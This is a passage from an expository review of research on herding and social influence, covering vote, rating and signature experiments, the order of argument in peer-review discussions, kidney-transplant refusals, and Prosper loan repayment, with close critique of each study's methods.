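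Friends of a comment's writer were also quicker to add to a positive score and to counter a negative one. These votes may express loyalty rather than a belief that earlier voters were right. If so, part of the rise in scores is weak evidence of how people learn from strangers.

### Random votes on Reddit

Reddit, a much larger site of the same type, ranks posts partly by score. For *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) ran a program there from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, the program picked the newest post and randomly assigned it an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. It cast the vote after a random delay of up to an hour and recorded the post's score four days later. The experiment covered 93,019 posts, and the researchers subtracted their own votes before comparing the groups.

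A random up-vote raised the final score by 11% on average, and a random down-vote lowered it by 5%. Most posts were barely affected. The typical post ended with a score of 2 with or without the extra up-vote, and 1 after a down-vote. The gains came mainly among successful posts. An up-vote made a post 8% more likely to reach a score of 1,000 and 25% more likely to reach 2,000. Very few posts reach these scores, so chance could have affected both figures substantially. Delaying the vote by up to an hour made little difference.

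The drop after a down-vote may not contradict Muchnik and colleagues' finding that corrections cancelled out such drops. An effect of 5% would be hard to detect among their 1,942 down-voted comments, whereas Glenski and colleagues had almost 31,000 down-voted posts. The sites also worked differently. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) argues that the gain from up-votes on Reddit came largely from visibility. An extra up-vote moves a post up the page, more people see it, and most people who vote on Reddit vote up. This can happen even if no user looks at the score, as in the ranking models described earlier.

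Glenski and Weninger got different results when they repeated the experiment with comments. Up-votes did not significantly raise the average score, but down-votes lowered it by 37%. They suggest that one down-vote may be enough to hide a comment in long discussions, where Reddit shows only the top 200 comments at first.

The comment results are less trustworthy than the post results. The program was supposed to choose each treatment with equal probability, so the three groups should differ in size by a few hundred at most. The post groups do, but the comment groups contain 35,704 up-voted, 31,830 down-voted and 28,952 untouched comments, a gap far too large for chance. Either the program did not assign the treatments equally or comments dropped out of the data at different rates. If they dropped out for reasons connected with their scores, randomisation no longer ensures that the groups were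 equally good.

Software that learns from its users can also amplify the effect of a small change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment on a video platform that altered at most one in 400 of the videos recommended to each user in the treated group. Total use rose by about 2% during the week of the campaign and night-time use by nearly 15%, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks. The paper attributes the size of the effect to the recommender system adapting to the change. A randomised experiment on a modern platform therefore measures the combined response of the users and the software, and imitation may account for only part of it.

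### Money, ratings, awards and signatures

In 2014, van de Rijt and three colleagues ran experiments on four sites that reward people in different ways, to test whether arbitrary early success leads to more success. Healy (2014) quotes their methods and results at length. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, they donated to 100 of 200 new, unfunded projects. On Epinions, which paid reviewers according to how helpful readers found their reviews, they rated a random subset of 305 new reviews "very helpful". On the petition site Change.org, they added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 early petitions. The table shows only what other people then gave.

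| Site | What other people gave | Average without the push | Average with the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | Donations | 1.11 | 2.49 |
| Epinions | Positive ratings, after two weeks | 11.4 | 14.9 |
| Change.org | Signatures, after two weeks | 1.74 | 2.32 |

On Kickstarter, 70% of the projects that received a donation from the researchers attracted another donor, compared with 39% of the rest. The difference on Change.org could have been due to chance (p = 0.079).

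The fourth site was Wikipedia, where editors give one another awards for good work. Van de Rijt's team gave awards to some of 521 editors from the most productive 1%, and those editors went on to receive more awards from other people than equally productive editors did. Randomisation shows that the first award caused this difference, but the editors may have earned the later awards by doing more work, rather than because other people noticed the first one. *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (Restivo and van de Rijt, 2012) reported an earlier experiment of the same kind, in which an award increased an editor's productivity by 60%.

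The owner of a Kickstarter project or an Epinions review might work harder after a gift. For example, a creator who sees a first donation may promote the project more actively, and some later donations would then come from people who never looked at the donor count.

### Whether a larger push has a larger effect

Van de Rijt's team then varied the size of the gift on Kickstarter. Some projects got nothing, some got 1% of their target from one donor, and some got 4% from four donors, so the typical donation was the same size in both funded groups. Other people donated to 32% of the projects with no gift, 74% of those with one donor and 87% of those with four. The increase from 74% to 87% was not statistically significant. According to Yong's *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success* (2014), four "very helpful" ratings on Epinions likewise did little more for a review than one.

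These results suggest that the first sign of support matters most. A project with no donors may look as if others have already rejected it, and a single donation removes that impression. But the Kickstarter measure exaggerates how quickly the benefit shrinks, because 74% of projects with one donor already attracted another, which left little room for growth. The odds of attracting another donor were about 0.5 to 1 with no gift, 2.8 to 1 with one donor and 6.7 to 1 with four. The three additional donors therefore more than doubled the odds, although the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

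The evidence from petitions is clearer because the researchers could control the petitions as well as the signatures. In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) wrote 400 petitions asking American states to raise taxes on the rich, and had supportive volunteers provide the first 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Even 59 signatures were too few to put a petition on the site's list of popular petitions, so any later difference came from people seeing the number of signatures and not from the site promoting the petition.

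The next table gives the average number of signatures from the public. One person signed 321 of the 400 petitions. Van de Rijt and colleagues doubted that people like this judged each petition separately, so they also did a second count that included only people who signed a single petition.

| Signatures at the start | All later signatures | From people who signed only one petition |
|---|---|---|
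| 5 | 4.13 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 4.06 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 4.33 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 4.49 | 0.81 |

Petitions given more initial signatures gained more afterwards, but it took about 150 initial signatures to gain one more. The trend was statistically significant only when van de Rijt and colleagues left out the repeat signers. They conclude that the effect of signature counts alone is too weak to explain why some petitions succeed and others fail, though they expect a stronger effect where people see that their friends have signed, or where early success brings a petition to more people's attention.

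The effect of an early push depends heavily on what it changes. The single vote on Reddit could move a post up the page, and a Kickstarter donation gave a project its first support. The extra signatures only raised a count that was already above zero.

### The first argument in a review discussion

Committees may also herd by following whoever speaks first. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi et al., 2023) tested this at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference. Three or four reviewers score each submission independently, read one another's reviews and the authors' reply, and then discuss the paper online without knowing one another's names.

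Stelmakh and colleagues selected 1,544 borderline papers whose reviewers disagreed. For 755 of them, chosen at random, they asked the reviewer with the most favourable score to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable reviewer to contribute. For the other 789 they reversed the order. They asked both reviewers in each case so that the two groups would have similar participants and differ only in the order. The 2,797 reviewers who joined the discussions did not know about the experiment.

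Reviewers could ignore the request, but many followed it. The most favourable reviewer opened the discussion for 53% of the papers in the favourable-first group and 9% of those in the unfavourable-first group. The reviewers who opened had initially given an average score of 4.03 in the favourable-first group and 2.76 in the unfavourable-first group, on a scale of 1 to 6.

If the opening argument swayed the others, papers in the favourable-first group should have been accepted more often. The conference accepted 21% of them, compared with 25% of the unfavourable-first group. This difference is the opposite of what herding would produce, and it could well be due to chance (p = 0.104). The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher for the favourable-first group.

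A large effect is unlikely, even allowing for the reviewers who ignored the request. The request changed who opened the discussion for roughly 44% of papers. If it affected only those papers, an upper limit of 1 point across the whole group means an advantage of at most about 2 points among them.

Reviewers did influence one another. Their scores for a paper moved closer together, by about the same amount in both groups, and those who had opened the discussion moved towards the average. But the average score hardly changed in either group, so it made no difference which side spoke first. This is probably because everyone had written down an opinion and could read the others' before the discussion began, so the first speaker was not the first source of information, unlike the first person in a cascade model.

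The trial therefore provides little evidence about committees whose members arrive without a view. Stelmakh and colleagues cite earlier studies of group discussion in which the first proposal predicted the group's decision better than the members' initial opinions did. The trial also does not show that discussion makes reviews more reliable. In other studies they cite, discussion increased agreement among reviewers within a panel, but not between separate panels considering the same submission.

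### Whether the better item lost

Most of these experiments were not designed to show whether a worse item beat a better one. Van de Rijt's team chose only Epinions reviews they considered very helpful and only highly productive Wikipedia editors. This made the comparison between pushed and unpushed items cleaner, but when all the candidates are good, it does little harm if luck decides which does best.

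The average effects are also too small to overturn large differences in quality. Suppose one comment on the news site would score 2 without interference and another would score 3. A false up-vote that raises the first score by 25% takes it to 2.5, which is still below the second. The order changes only when the two scores are close, or when the up-voted comment gains much more than the average. Researchers cannot identify which comments gained that much, because they never see how the same comment would have scored without the vote.

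Under van de Rijt's condition, lock-in depends on shares, so a lasting gap is not enough to show it. If a pushed review stays three ratings ahead of an equally good one while both collect hundreds more, its lead shrinks as a share of the total.

Later votes and clicks may not measure approval. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports a Facebook experiment that varied the comments shown beneath ads. Ads with opposing comments drew significantly more interactions and link clicks than ads with supportive ones. Donati (2026) describes a companion experiment in which opposing comments gave people a worse opinion of the organisation behind the post and led them to donate less.

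Experiments on prediction markets come closer to testing whether a random push makes the crowd's answer worse. People in these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, made trades that shifted the price at random in 817 markets and followed the prices hour by hour. The trades carried no information about the events, so if the earlier prices were good estimates, any lasting shift made the estimates worse. For example, if an event has a 60% chance, moving the price from 60% to 70% raises the expected squared error of the forecast from 0.24 to 0.25.

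The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Anyone who noticed a wrong price could have made money by trading against it, an incentive that voters on a news site do not have, but this did not remove the error completely. Prices were harder to shift in markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probability estimates. Traders in those markets are more likely to have another way to judge whether the price is right.

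## Platform records: telling imitation apart from quality

Rasooly and Rozzi knew that their trades carried no information because they had chosen them at random. Most researchers who study herding have only the records that a site or market routinely keeps. These records cover far more choices than most experiments, often with real money at stake, but an item in them may have become popular because it was good.

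People may choose the same item because they copy one another, because it is good, because they share tastes, or because the site shows everyone the same list. Earlier choices can therefore predict later ones even if nobody pays attention to anyone else. Suppose half of all programs on a site are good and half are poor, and that 60% of visitors would download a good one and 20% a poor one. The second visitor then has a 50% chance of downloading a program that the first downloaded, and a 33% chance of downloading one that the first did not. A researcher who cannot see quality might conclude that the first download caused this difference, although neither visitor knew what the other had done.

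Zhang (2009), in *The Sound of Silence*, recalls a classic study that attributed the spread of the antibiotic tetracycline among doctors to their influence on one another. Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalysed the study in 2001 and found that marketing explained the spread instead.

To isolate imitation, researchers look for a pattern that imitation would produce and the other causes would not. They can find one in a sudden change in an item's displayed rank, the order in which people chose, or a difference between friends and strangers.

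### Software downloads and displayed rank

For *Analysis of Herding on the Internet*, Duan, Gu and Whinston (2005) collected daily data from CNET Download.com, a library of more than 30,000 programs that were free to download. The site updated each program's download total every day and published a weekly list of the most popular titles.

Their first analysis covered spyware-removal programs over 24 days in January 2005. They compared each program with itself on different days, which removes the effect of any quality that stays constant. They tested whether a program's share of a day's downloads rose with its total downloads through the previous day. For a newly posted program, an extra million earlier downloads was associated with a share about 4.5 percentage points larger. The effect weakened as a program aged and, by their estimates, would disappear after about 650 days. User ratings had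 no detectable effect.

This method cannot control for anything that changes during the 24 days. If a magazine praises a program, the program's daily share rises and its total grows faster, so the two move together without any copying. The result for user ratings is also weak evidence, because a program's average rating probably changes little in 24 days, and comparing a program with itself cannot detect the effect of something that hardly varies.

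The later and fuller study, *Informational cascades and software adoption on the Internet* (Duan, Gu and Whinston, 2009), examined changes in rank. Suppose the tenth program on a list has 5,010 downloads and the eleventh has 5,000. If the eleventh overtakes the tenth, their ranks swap even though neither program's quality nor its number of users has changed much. Causes that build up gradually, such as word of mouth, should therefore change downloads only slightly at that moment. Duan and colleagues found distinct jumps and drops in downloads when ranks changed, even after controlling for word of mouth, the benefit of using the same program as other people, and the usual rise and decline of a new product.

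They also found that user reviews made no difference to downloads of the most popular program, but mattered more the lower a program ranked. A cascade would produce this pattern, since people who follow the crowd regardless of other evidence would ignore reviews.

A change in rank affects what people know about a program's popularity, but it can also affect how easily they find the program. Users who just take the first title on a list would produce the same jumps, and would also ignore the top program's reviews. The Beijing restaurant experiment could separate these effects because some diners saw a plaque that drew attention to dishes without marking them as popular. Duan and colleagues also had no record of users' private opinions of the programs, so their data are consistent with a cascade but cannot show that anyone set aside contrary evidence.

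Zhao, Tian and Xue (2020) tackled this problem by studying what people did after downloading an app. People who download a high-ranked app because it suits them should tend to keep it, while those who follow the ranking against their own judgement should be more likely to regret it later. Among apps with the same number of downloads, users abandoned the higher-ranked ones more often. The link was stronger for complex apps and apps with higher ratings.

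Higher abandonment of high-ranked apps is better evidence that rank draws in people whom the app does not suit, because a high rank that merely reflected quality should go with less abandonment. Visibility could still explain the pattern, since an app at the top of a list also attracts casual users who would never have looked for it. A deleted app does not always mean that the user chose badly, because a popular app takes little effort to try if it is free, and a sensible person may try several and keep one.

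### Separating influence from value in a series of ratings

Someone who rates a product has usually used it, so they have much better private evidence of its quality than someone deciding whether to download a program. If earlier ratings still affect theirs, the average rating no longer measures what buyers independently thought.

Wang, Wang and Wang (2014), in *Quantifying herding effects in crowd wisdom*, modeled how earlier ratings affect later ones and fitted the model to large, long-term sets of customer ratings. The model is meant to separate a product's inherent value from the bias that comes from seeing other people's ratings. Wang and Wang (2014), in *Why Amazon's ratings might mislead you*, used the same approach to measure herding in product ratings and to suggest ways of detecting manipulation.

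A simplified equation, which is not the one Wang and colleagues used, illustrates how such a separation can work. Suppose the next rating is on average

(1 − *w*)*q* + *wm*,

where *q* is the rating that buyers would give if they saw no others, *m* is the average on display, and *w* is the weight that buyers give to that average. If *w* is zero, ratings scatter around *q* from the start, whatever came before. If *w* is above zero, a lucky early rating raises the ones that follow it. A researcher who has the ratings in order can therefore estimate *w* from how strongly new ratings follow the displayed average, and then work back to *q*.

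Suppose buyers would give a product 3 stars on average, but the first buyer gives it 5. Without influence, the average after a hundred ratings should be about 3.02. If *w* is 0.5, it should be about 3.23, and even after a thousand ratings it should still be about 3.07. The bias shrinks because buyers keep giving some weight to their own experience, but far more slowly than it would without influence.

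Wang and colleagues report that their model accurately predicts how a product's ratings will accumulate in the long run from its early ratings alone. This is a demanding test of whether the model describes the path of ratings correctly, but a much weaker test of whether influence causes that path. Suppose ten devoted fans buy a product first and give it 5 stars, and the next ninety buyers give it 3. The average after a hundred ratings is 3.2, almost the same as in the example with influence, although no buyer influenced another. If the fans became rarer gradually, the two paths would be even harder to tell apart.

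A model that attributed this decline to influence might predict later ratings well but still misestimate the product's value. To rule this out, researchers need to know who bought early and why, or to randomly change some ratings, as Muchnik and colleagues did with votes on comments.

### Friends and strangers

Comparing two sources of influence can help tell imitation from quality when one source alone is not enough. Lee, Hosanagar and Tan (2015), in *Do I Follow My Friends or the Crowd?*, studied how online movie ratings responded to earlier ratings by strangers and by friends. They found that strangers' ratings pulled later ones towards them or pushed them away, depending on how popular the movie was, while friends' ratings always pulled later ones towards them.

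The movie's quality cannot explain both effects. If earlier and later ratings were related only because both reflected how good the movie was, high ratings from the crowd would go only with high later ratings. Either some people rated differently because of the earlier ratings they saw, or late raters differed from early ones. The second possibility is realistic, because enthusiasts often see a movie in its first week and others wait.

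The result for friends is harder to interpret because friends tend to like the same movies. Two friends who both enjoy horror would give a horror movie similar ratings even if neither saw the other's. Comparing friends with strangers does not rule out this explanation, and may strengthen it, because friends share more tastes than strangers do. To separate influence from shared taste, researchers could compare two people's ratings from before and after they could see each other's. If the earlier ratings were just as similar, shared taste would be enough to explain the similarity.

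Lee and colleagues also found that people gave higher ratings when more friends could see them. Raters learn nothing about the movie from the size of their audience, so neither learning nor quality can explain this. People may want to appear generous or avoid criticising something their friends like. Sociable people might also give high ratings whoever is watching. Researchers can test this by following the same person's ratings as they gain friends.

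Sunder, Kim and Yorkston (2020), in *What Drives Herding Behavior in Online Ratings?*, added the rater's experience to the comparison of crowd and friend influence. The crowd influenced the average rater more than friends did. Experienced raters gave the crowd less weight but still followed their friends.

People who have rated many products have reason to trust their own judgement more, so the first part of this result fits the idea that people follow the crowd to learn from it. If people also followed friends only to learn, experience should probably reduce friends' influence too. Friends may be better guides because their tastes are similar, but the result would also arise if experienced raters did not want to disagree with people they knew, or if similar tastes alone made their ratings alike.

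### How busy and how long-lived a herd is

Most of these studies test whether people follow others at all. Nielsen, Kaiser and Glückstad (2024), in *The effect of macroscopic herd inputs on individual investment behaviour*, tested whether it matters how many people are in the herd at the time and how long it has lasted. They used records from 2014 to April 2021 from Lendino, a Danish website where individuals lend to businesses. Investors could see the timing and amount of every earlier investment in a campaign. The analysis covered 27,475 investments, most of them between 1,000 and 3,000 Danish kroner.

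Nielsen and colleagues calculated how much a campaign's daily number of investments would typically vary around its average if investors acted independently. They defined a herd as starting when the number on one day exceeded the average by more than that. For a campaign averaging four investments a day, six in one day would be enough. By this definition, 44% of the investments took place during herds.

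Six investments in a day is a low threshold. If investors acted independently, a campaign averaging four investments a day would still receive six or more on about 21% of days. A newsletter mention could also produce a burst without investors following each other. The timing of investments can therefore show that a campaign was unusually busy, but not why.

Within herds, the amount each person invested fell and then rose as the number of investors in the previous 24 hours increased. In the fullest version of the analysis, the amount was lowest after about 30 investors, when it was roughly a third smaller than after one. After 330 investors, the most in the data, it was about 40% larger than at its lowest. The amount also rose with the age of the herd, by about 7% after a day, and few herds lasted much longer. Both effects were much weaker outside herds.

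Nielsen and colleagues interpret this as scepticism towards a sudden rush and trust in interest that persists. A rational investor might well treat lasting interest as stronger evidence, because later investors have had more time to examine the loan. But the whole analysis accounts for only about 11% of the variation in amounts, and the amounts may also depend on which investors arrive on which days. A newsletter could bring in many people who each invest the minimum, which would lower the average on busy days even if no investor changed their mind.

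The analysis controlled for the campaign's size and sector, the date, and the investor's sex, age and experience. It had no good measure of each loan's risk, so investors may have stayed interested longer and put in more simply because some loans were better. Nielsen and colleagues say their data cannot establish cause. The records also include only people who invested, so they show how much people put in but not whether a herd persuaded anyone to invest who would otherwise have declined.

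### The kidney queue

Zhang studied kidney transplants in the United States, a setting outside the web where the order of decisions is known and people see very little else about one another. The allocation system ranks compatible patients for a deceased donor's kidney by a points formula based mostly on waiting time. It offers the kidney to the first patient and, after each refusal, to the next. A patient who receives an offer therefore knows that everyone ahead has refused, but not why. Patients cannot discuss the kidney with one another, they gain nothing from agreeing, and fashion does not influence their choices.

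Refusals matter because kidneys are scarce and do not last. In 2006, 65,199 people were on the American waiting list for kidneys, yet hospitals discarded more than 10% of the kidneys from deceased donors because patients kept refusing them. Hospitals normally discard a kidney if nobody has accepted it within 48 hours.

Zhang examined 9,384 decisions by 338 patients with blood type A in one part of Texas. Patients accepted only 2.9% of offers, and the average kidney went to the 34th person in the queue. Patients eventually accepted all 275 kidneys in the data, so the records do not directly show how many usable kidneys went to waste.

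The first test used 58 pairs of kidneys, each pair from a single donor. The two kidneys in a pair had the same clinical measurements and the same pool of eligible patients. On average, the kidney accepted sooner went to the 30th patient and the other to the 45th. Zhang treats this gap as first evidence that early refusals lead to more refusals, but it proves little, because sorting each pair by which kidney was accepted first guarantees a gap. Two positions drawn at random from a bell curve with the same spread as the sample's would differ by about 22 places on average, more than the 15 Zhang observed.

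The second test compared all the decisions while controlling for the measured features of the kidney and the patient. Each earlier refusal lowered the odds of acceptance by about 1.4%, so thirty refusals lowered them by about a third. The main rival explanation for this result is that doctors can see defects missing from the data. If every doctor noticed the same flaw, patients would refuse the kidney one after another without learning anything from earlier refusals.

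Zhang tested this explanation with a model in which each kidney has a hidden quality and each patient receives a private signal about it, such as a doctor's opinion. Patients can also refuse a kidney and wait for a better one. If the signals contain no error, every patient knows the hidden quality and learns nothing from earlier refusals. If they contain error, the next patient can infer from a refusal that the previous patient's signal was probably unfavorable. The estimated error was clearly above zero, and the model with learning from refusals fitted the decisions better than one in which all patients shared the same hidden information.

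As Zhang notes, that conclusion depends on the assumed shape of the distributions. Under both explanations, a kidney that has been refused many times is likely to be refused again. They differ only in how the chance of acceptance should change along the queue. Zhang also did not test a mixture, in which all the doctors know some facts missing from the data and patients also learn from refusals. One result suggests that such facts exist. Kidneys stored for longer were more likely to be accepted, although storage damages them. Zhang attributes this to doctors rejecting an obviously poor kidney at once and taking longer over a borderline one. If so, some refusals that the model counts as imitation may have been based on what every doctor could see. The same error could arise if one doctor assessed a kidney for several patients in the queue.

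According to the model, some refusals reveal far more about a kidney than others. About 11% of patients at the front of the queue are there because their tissue matches the donor's perfectly, and a refusal by one of them suggests that the kidney is poor. The next dozen or so have usually waited a long time and will keep their place for the next offer, so they can turn down anything less than an ideal kidney, and their refusals reveal little. Refusals by patients further back reveal more, until so many of those patients are following the others that each new refusal again adds little. Patients cannot tell which kind of refusal they are seeing. Zhang said in MIT News' *Observing the observers* that a person may have declined because of illness or a religious holiday.

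Zhang then used the model to simulate 10,000 kidneys under different rules about what patients know. The table compares patients' decisions with those they would make if they knew each kidney's true quality. The last column gives patients' total expected benefit, which would be 102.6 with that knowledge.

| What patients know besides their own signal | Right decisions | Good kidneys wrongly refused | Poor kidneys wrongly accepted | Total benefit |
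|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier patients | 88.2% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 64.9 |
| That earlier patients refused | 89.1% | 10.1% | 0.8% | 88.6 |
| Earlier patients' signals | 97.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 102.2 |

The two middle columns are shares of all decisions. Patients who learned from refusals turned down good kidneys more than twice as often as patients who ignored them, but they were better off overall. A kidney that reaches the fortieth patient is worse than average, and patients who ignored refusals accepted too many poor ones. Patients who could see one another's signals did almost as well as if they had known each kidney's true quality, so most of the remaining loss came from seeing refusals without the reasons for them.

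## Online lending: whether the herd chose loans that were repaid

Online lending allows a more direct check on whether people chose well than Zhang's kidney records, which do not show how a refused kidney would have worked for the patient who refused it. The estimate of mistaken refusals therefore came from a model. A lending site records who put money into which loan, how much and in what order. Lenders lose their own money if they choose badly, and within a few years each borrower has either repaid or defaulted.

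### How a listing worked

A borrower on Prosper posted a listing with the amount they wanted, the highest interest rate they would pay and a closing date, usually seven days away. Prosper used a credit bureau score to grade borrowers from AA down to HR, for "high risk". It did not verify borrowers' reported income or jobs, according to *In the Matter of Prosper Marketplace, Inc* (2008), an order from the SEC, the American securities regulator. Each lender offered a sum and named the lowest rate they would accept. Once the offers covered the whole loan, lenders could still join until the listing closed, but only by bidding the rate down. Every loan ran for 36 months, with no collateral.

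In *Rational Herding in Microloan Markets*, Zhang and Liu (2012) followed a random sample of 49,693 listings from February 2006 to September 2008, and only 12.3% reached their target. Their figures imply that about 61% of AA listings succeeded, but fewer than 2% of HR listings, which made up half of the sample. Money offered to a failed listing earned nothing, so lenders had a reason to check how much others had already offered. The site showed the percentage funded as a coloured bar and let lenders sort listings by it.

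Some bids on Prosper came from "Portfolio Plans", which bid automatically on loans with a chosen level of risk and return. Several plans could bid on the same loan in a row, which would look like herding in the record even though none of those lenders had seen the listing.

Prosper also accepted much riskier borrowers in those years than it did later. The SEC found that the site had sold unregistered securities until October 2008. Finovate reported that Prosper reopened after nine months of regulatory work with a minimum credit score of 640. That minimum would have excluded about four in five of the listings in Zhang and Liu's sample, and three in ten of those that reached their target.

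### Learning from others or copying them

Zhang and Liu wanted to know why listings that already had money attracted more. They call herding *rational* when lenders treat others' offers as evidence about the borrower, and *irrational* when lenders passively copy others or drift towards listings that stand out. As an example of irrational herding, they cite Simonsohn and Ariely's study of eBay bidders, who joined auctions that already had many bids and ignored the low starting prices that had attracted those bids.

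They first had to separate lenders' response to earlier money from their response to the borrower's merits. To do this, they compared each listing with itself from day to day, as Duan and colleagues had done with software downloads. Without this step, an extra $1,000 of earlier offers was associated with $377 more the next day. With it, and after allowing for lenders' preference for listings that were likely to succeed, the increase was $256. Hourly records gave nearly the same result.

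Zhang and Liu used the borrowers' credit grades to tell learning from copying. Suppose two listings each draw $1,000 on the first day, one from an AA borrower and one from an HR borrower. The AA borrower's grade is enough to explain the money in that listing. The people who backed the HR borrower presumably had some other reason, such as knowing the borrower personally. A lender who learns from others should therefore give more weight to the money in the HR listing, while one who copies would respond to both equally.

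Lenders behaved as if they were learning from earlier lenders. An extra $1,000 of earlier funding brought a high-risk listing $214 more the next day than it brought other listings. Earlier funding also had a stronger effect when borrowers had more debt relative to income, and a weaker one when they had endorsements from friends or belonged to a Prosper group, both of which lenders liked. Zhang and Liu found the pattern that learning predicts for seven of the eight features they examined; the exception was loan size.

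A given sum also attracted less new money when it came from many lenders than when it came from a few, the opposite of what redundancy neglect would produce. Lenders may have realised that some of the many had followed the rest. But they may also have taken one offer of $500 as a sign of more confidence than ten offers of $50.

The same difference between grades could arise because lenders wanted to avoid listings that would not be fully funded. So few HR listings were fully funded that $1,000 in one of them was much stronger evidence that the loan would go ahead than $1,000 in an AA listing. Zhang and Liu allowed for this motive, but assumed that its strength depended in the same way on the share of the loan still unfunded in every grade.

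Some lenders on Prosper probably followed others because they wanted to bid on loans that were likely to be funded. Herzenstein, Dholakia and Andrews (2011), in *Strategic Herding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Loan Auctions*, found that 1% more bids raised the likelihood of another bid by 15% before a listing reached its target, but by only 5% afterwards. That motive cannot explain the 5%, because by then the loan was sure to go ahead. *Overfunding and Signaling Effects of Herding Behavior in Crowdfunding* (2019), which covers 117,166 lending campaigns on 119 platforms in 37 countries, also reports herding after campaigns had reached their goals.

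Two further results support the view that lenders were learning from one another. On the first day of a listing, earlier money did not attract more money, and the borrower's features did not change the effect of earlier money in the predicted way. Zhang and Liu expected this, because people who lend early tend to rely on their own information. Lenders also responded more strongly to earlier money after Prosper began showing more about members and past defaults, and after each of its two user conferences. This fits with learning, because better-informed predecessors are more worth following. However, the website was also growing and changing in other ways, which a before-and-after comparison can only partly allow for.

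### Whether popular loans were repaid

Zhang and Liu had payment records for 5,940 of the loans. They found that the risk of default was about 0.2% lower for each additional percentage point of the target that lenders had offered. On average, successful listings drew offers for almost twice the amount requested, because lenders kept bidding after the target was reached. By this estimate, a loan with offers for twice its target was about 18% less likely to default at any given time than one that just reached it. Herzenstein and colleagues also found that loans with more herding were more likely to be repaid on time.

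This link does not show that following others improved lenders' choices, since independent lenders would also have offered more money to better borrowers. Every lender on Prosper could see the earlier bids, so the records cannot be used to measure how accurately lenders would have chosen on their own.

The borrower's credit grade may also explain part of the link between lenders' offers and repayment. Zhang and Liu's default analysis separated high-risk borrowers from the rest, but grouped grades AA through E together. It did include the maximum interest rate each borrower offered, which partly reflects the grade. If lenders offered more to AA borrowers only because of their grade, the offers would predict repayment without adding any information beyond the grade.

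Zhang and Liu also simulated what each listing would have raised if lenders had responded to earlier funding in the same way regardless of the borrower's features. The simulated sums predicted default less well than the actual sums, and Zhang and Liu took this as evidence for rational herding. But the simulation started from the first day's offers and left out anything that later lenders noticed for themselves, so the actual sums would probably have predicted default better even if no lender had learned from another.

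Lenders shared at least one mistaken belief. They lent more to members of Prosper groups, but these members were about twice as likely to default at any given time as similar borrowers. When many lenders misread the same public fact, they cannot correct the error by following one another.

The records also ended early. By August 2008, only 359 of the loans (6%) had defaulted, and most had a long time left to run.

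### How alike the contributions were

Dambanemuya and colleagues had repayment outcomes for far more loans, 27,624 from November 2005 to October 2008, with about 3.6 million contributions from 51,612 lenders. The loans total $174.6 million, almost exactly the SEC's figure for Prosper's lending, so the data include nearly every loan the site had made. Default rates ranged from 15% for borrowers with the best grade to 62% for those with the worst.

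They measured herding by whether lenders tended to give amounts similar to the previous lender's. In its simplest form, their *coefficient of herding* is the correlation between each contribution and the next one. If six lenders give $50, $50, $50, $200, $200 and $200, in that order, the correlation is 0.67. If the same amounts arrive as $50, $200, $50, $200, $50 and $200, it is −1.

The actual coefficient covers five consecutive contributions because a listing page showed the latest five. It ranged from −0.2 to 0.8, with a median of −0.005, so on a typical loan lenders did not match the amounts contributed just before theirs. The coefficient was somewhat higher on larger loans and on loans with more lenders.

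The published formula may treat small and large contributions differently. It appears to multiply together the differences between each of the five amounts and the average. If five lenders in a row give $25 to a loan that averages $80, all five differences are negative, and so is their product. Copying a small amount would then lower the coefficient, while copying a large amount would raise it. The versions with three and seven contributions that Dambanemuya and colleagues used as checks would have the same problem, but a version that compared only pairs of contributions would not.

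### When herding went with repayment

Dambanemuya and colleagues then tested whether herding predicted repayment, controlling for the borrower's credit grade and debts, the loan's size, the number of contributions and several other features. Herding alone did not significantly predict repayment (coefficient 0.184, standard error 0.207).

They next let the effect of herding depend on the lenders' record. For each lender, they calculated the share of previously backed loans that were repaid, and they averaged this over everyone who contributed to a loan. If *S* is that average, each unit of herding changes the log odds of repayment by

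−3.45 + 5.96*S*.

The coefficient of 5.96 has a standard error of 2.32, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The expression equals zero when *S* is 3.45/5.96, or about 0.58. Loans with more herding were therefore less likely to be repaid when the lenders' average past success was below 58%, and more likely when it was above. The median lender's success rate was 64%.

The table shows the size of these effects for a loan assumed to have a 64% chance of repayment when there is no herding and its lenders' average past success is 0.58. The loan's other features are assumed to stay the same.

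| Lenders' average past success | Chance of repayment, no herding | Chance of repayment, coefficient of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 57% | 55% |
| 0.58 | 64% | 64% |
| 0.70 | 74% | 76% |

A coefficient of 0.2 is well above the typical value, but it changes the chance of repayment by only two or three percentage points. Raising the lenders' average past success from 0.50 to 0.70 changes that chance by 17 points, even without herding.

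The overall fit of the models also suggests that herding mattered little. Dambanemuya and colleagues report the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra terms. Lower values are better. Adding the lenders' past success lowered the BIC from 31,811 to 31,539, but then adding the two herding terms raised it to 31,552. The herding terms improved the fit slightly, but by less than the penalty for including them.

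### Whether lenders were copying experts

Dambanemuya and colleagues conclude that herds led by expert lenders tend to choose loans that are repaid. But their regression uses the average record of everyone who contributed to a loan, not the record of the lenders others copied. A loan could have a high average because skilled lenders followed a novice. The researchers also drew networks showing who matched whose amount, but they present only three loans as examples.

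The lenders' records also include outcomes that nobody knew at the time. Each loan ran for three years, so even one made in November 2005 was not due to finish until after the last loans in the data had begun. Some earlier loans had already defaulted or been paid off early, but a median success rate of 64% probably depends mostly on later outcomes. Lenders who clicked on a name in 2007 could see which loans that person had backed, but not how most of them would end. The measure can identify lenders who chose well, but others could hardly have copied them because of their success rates.

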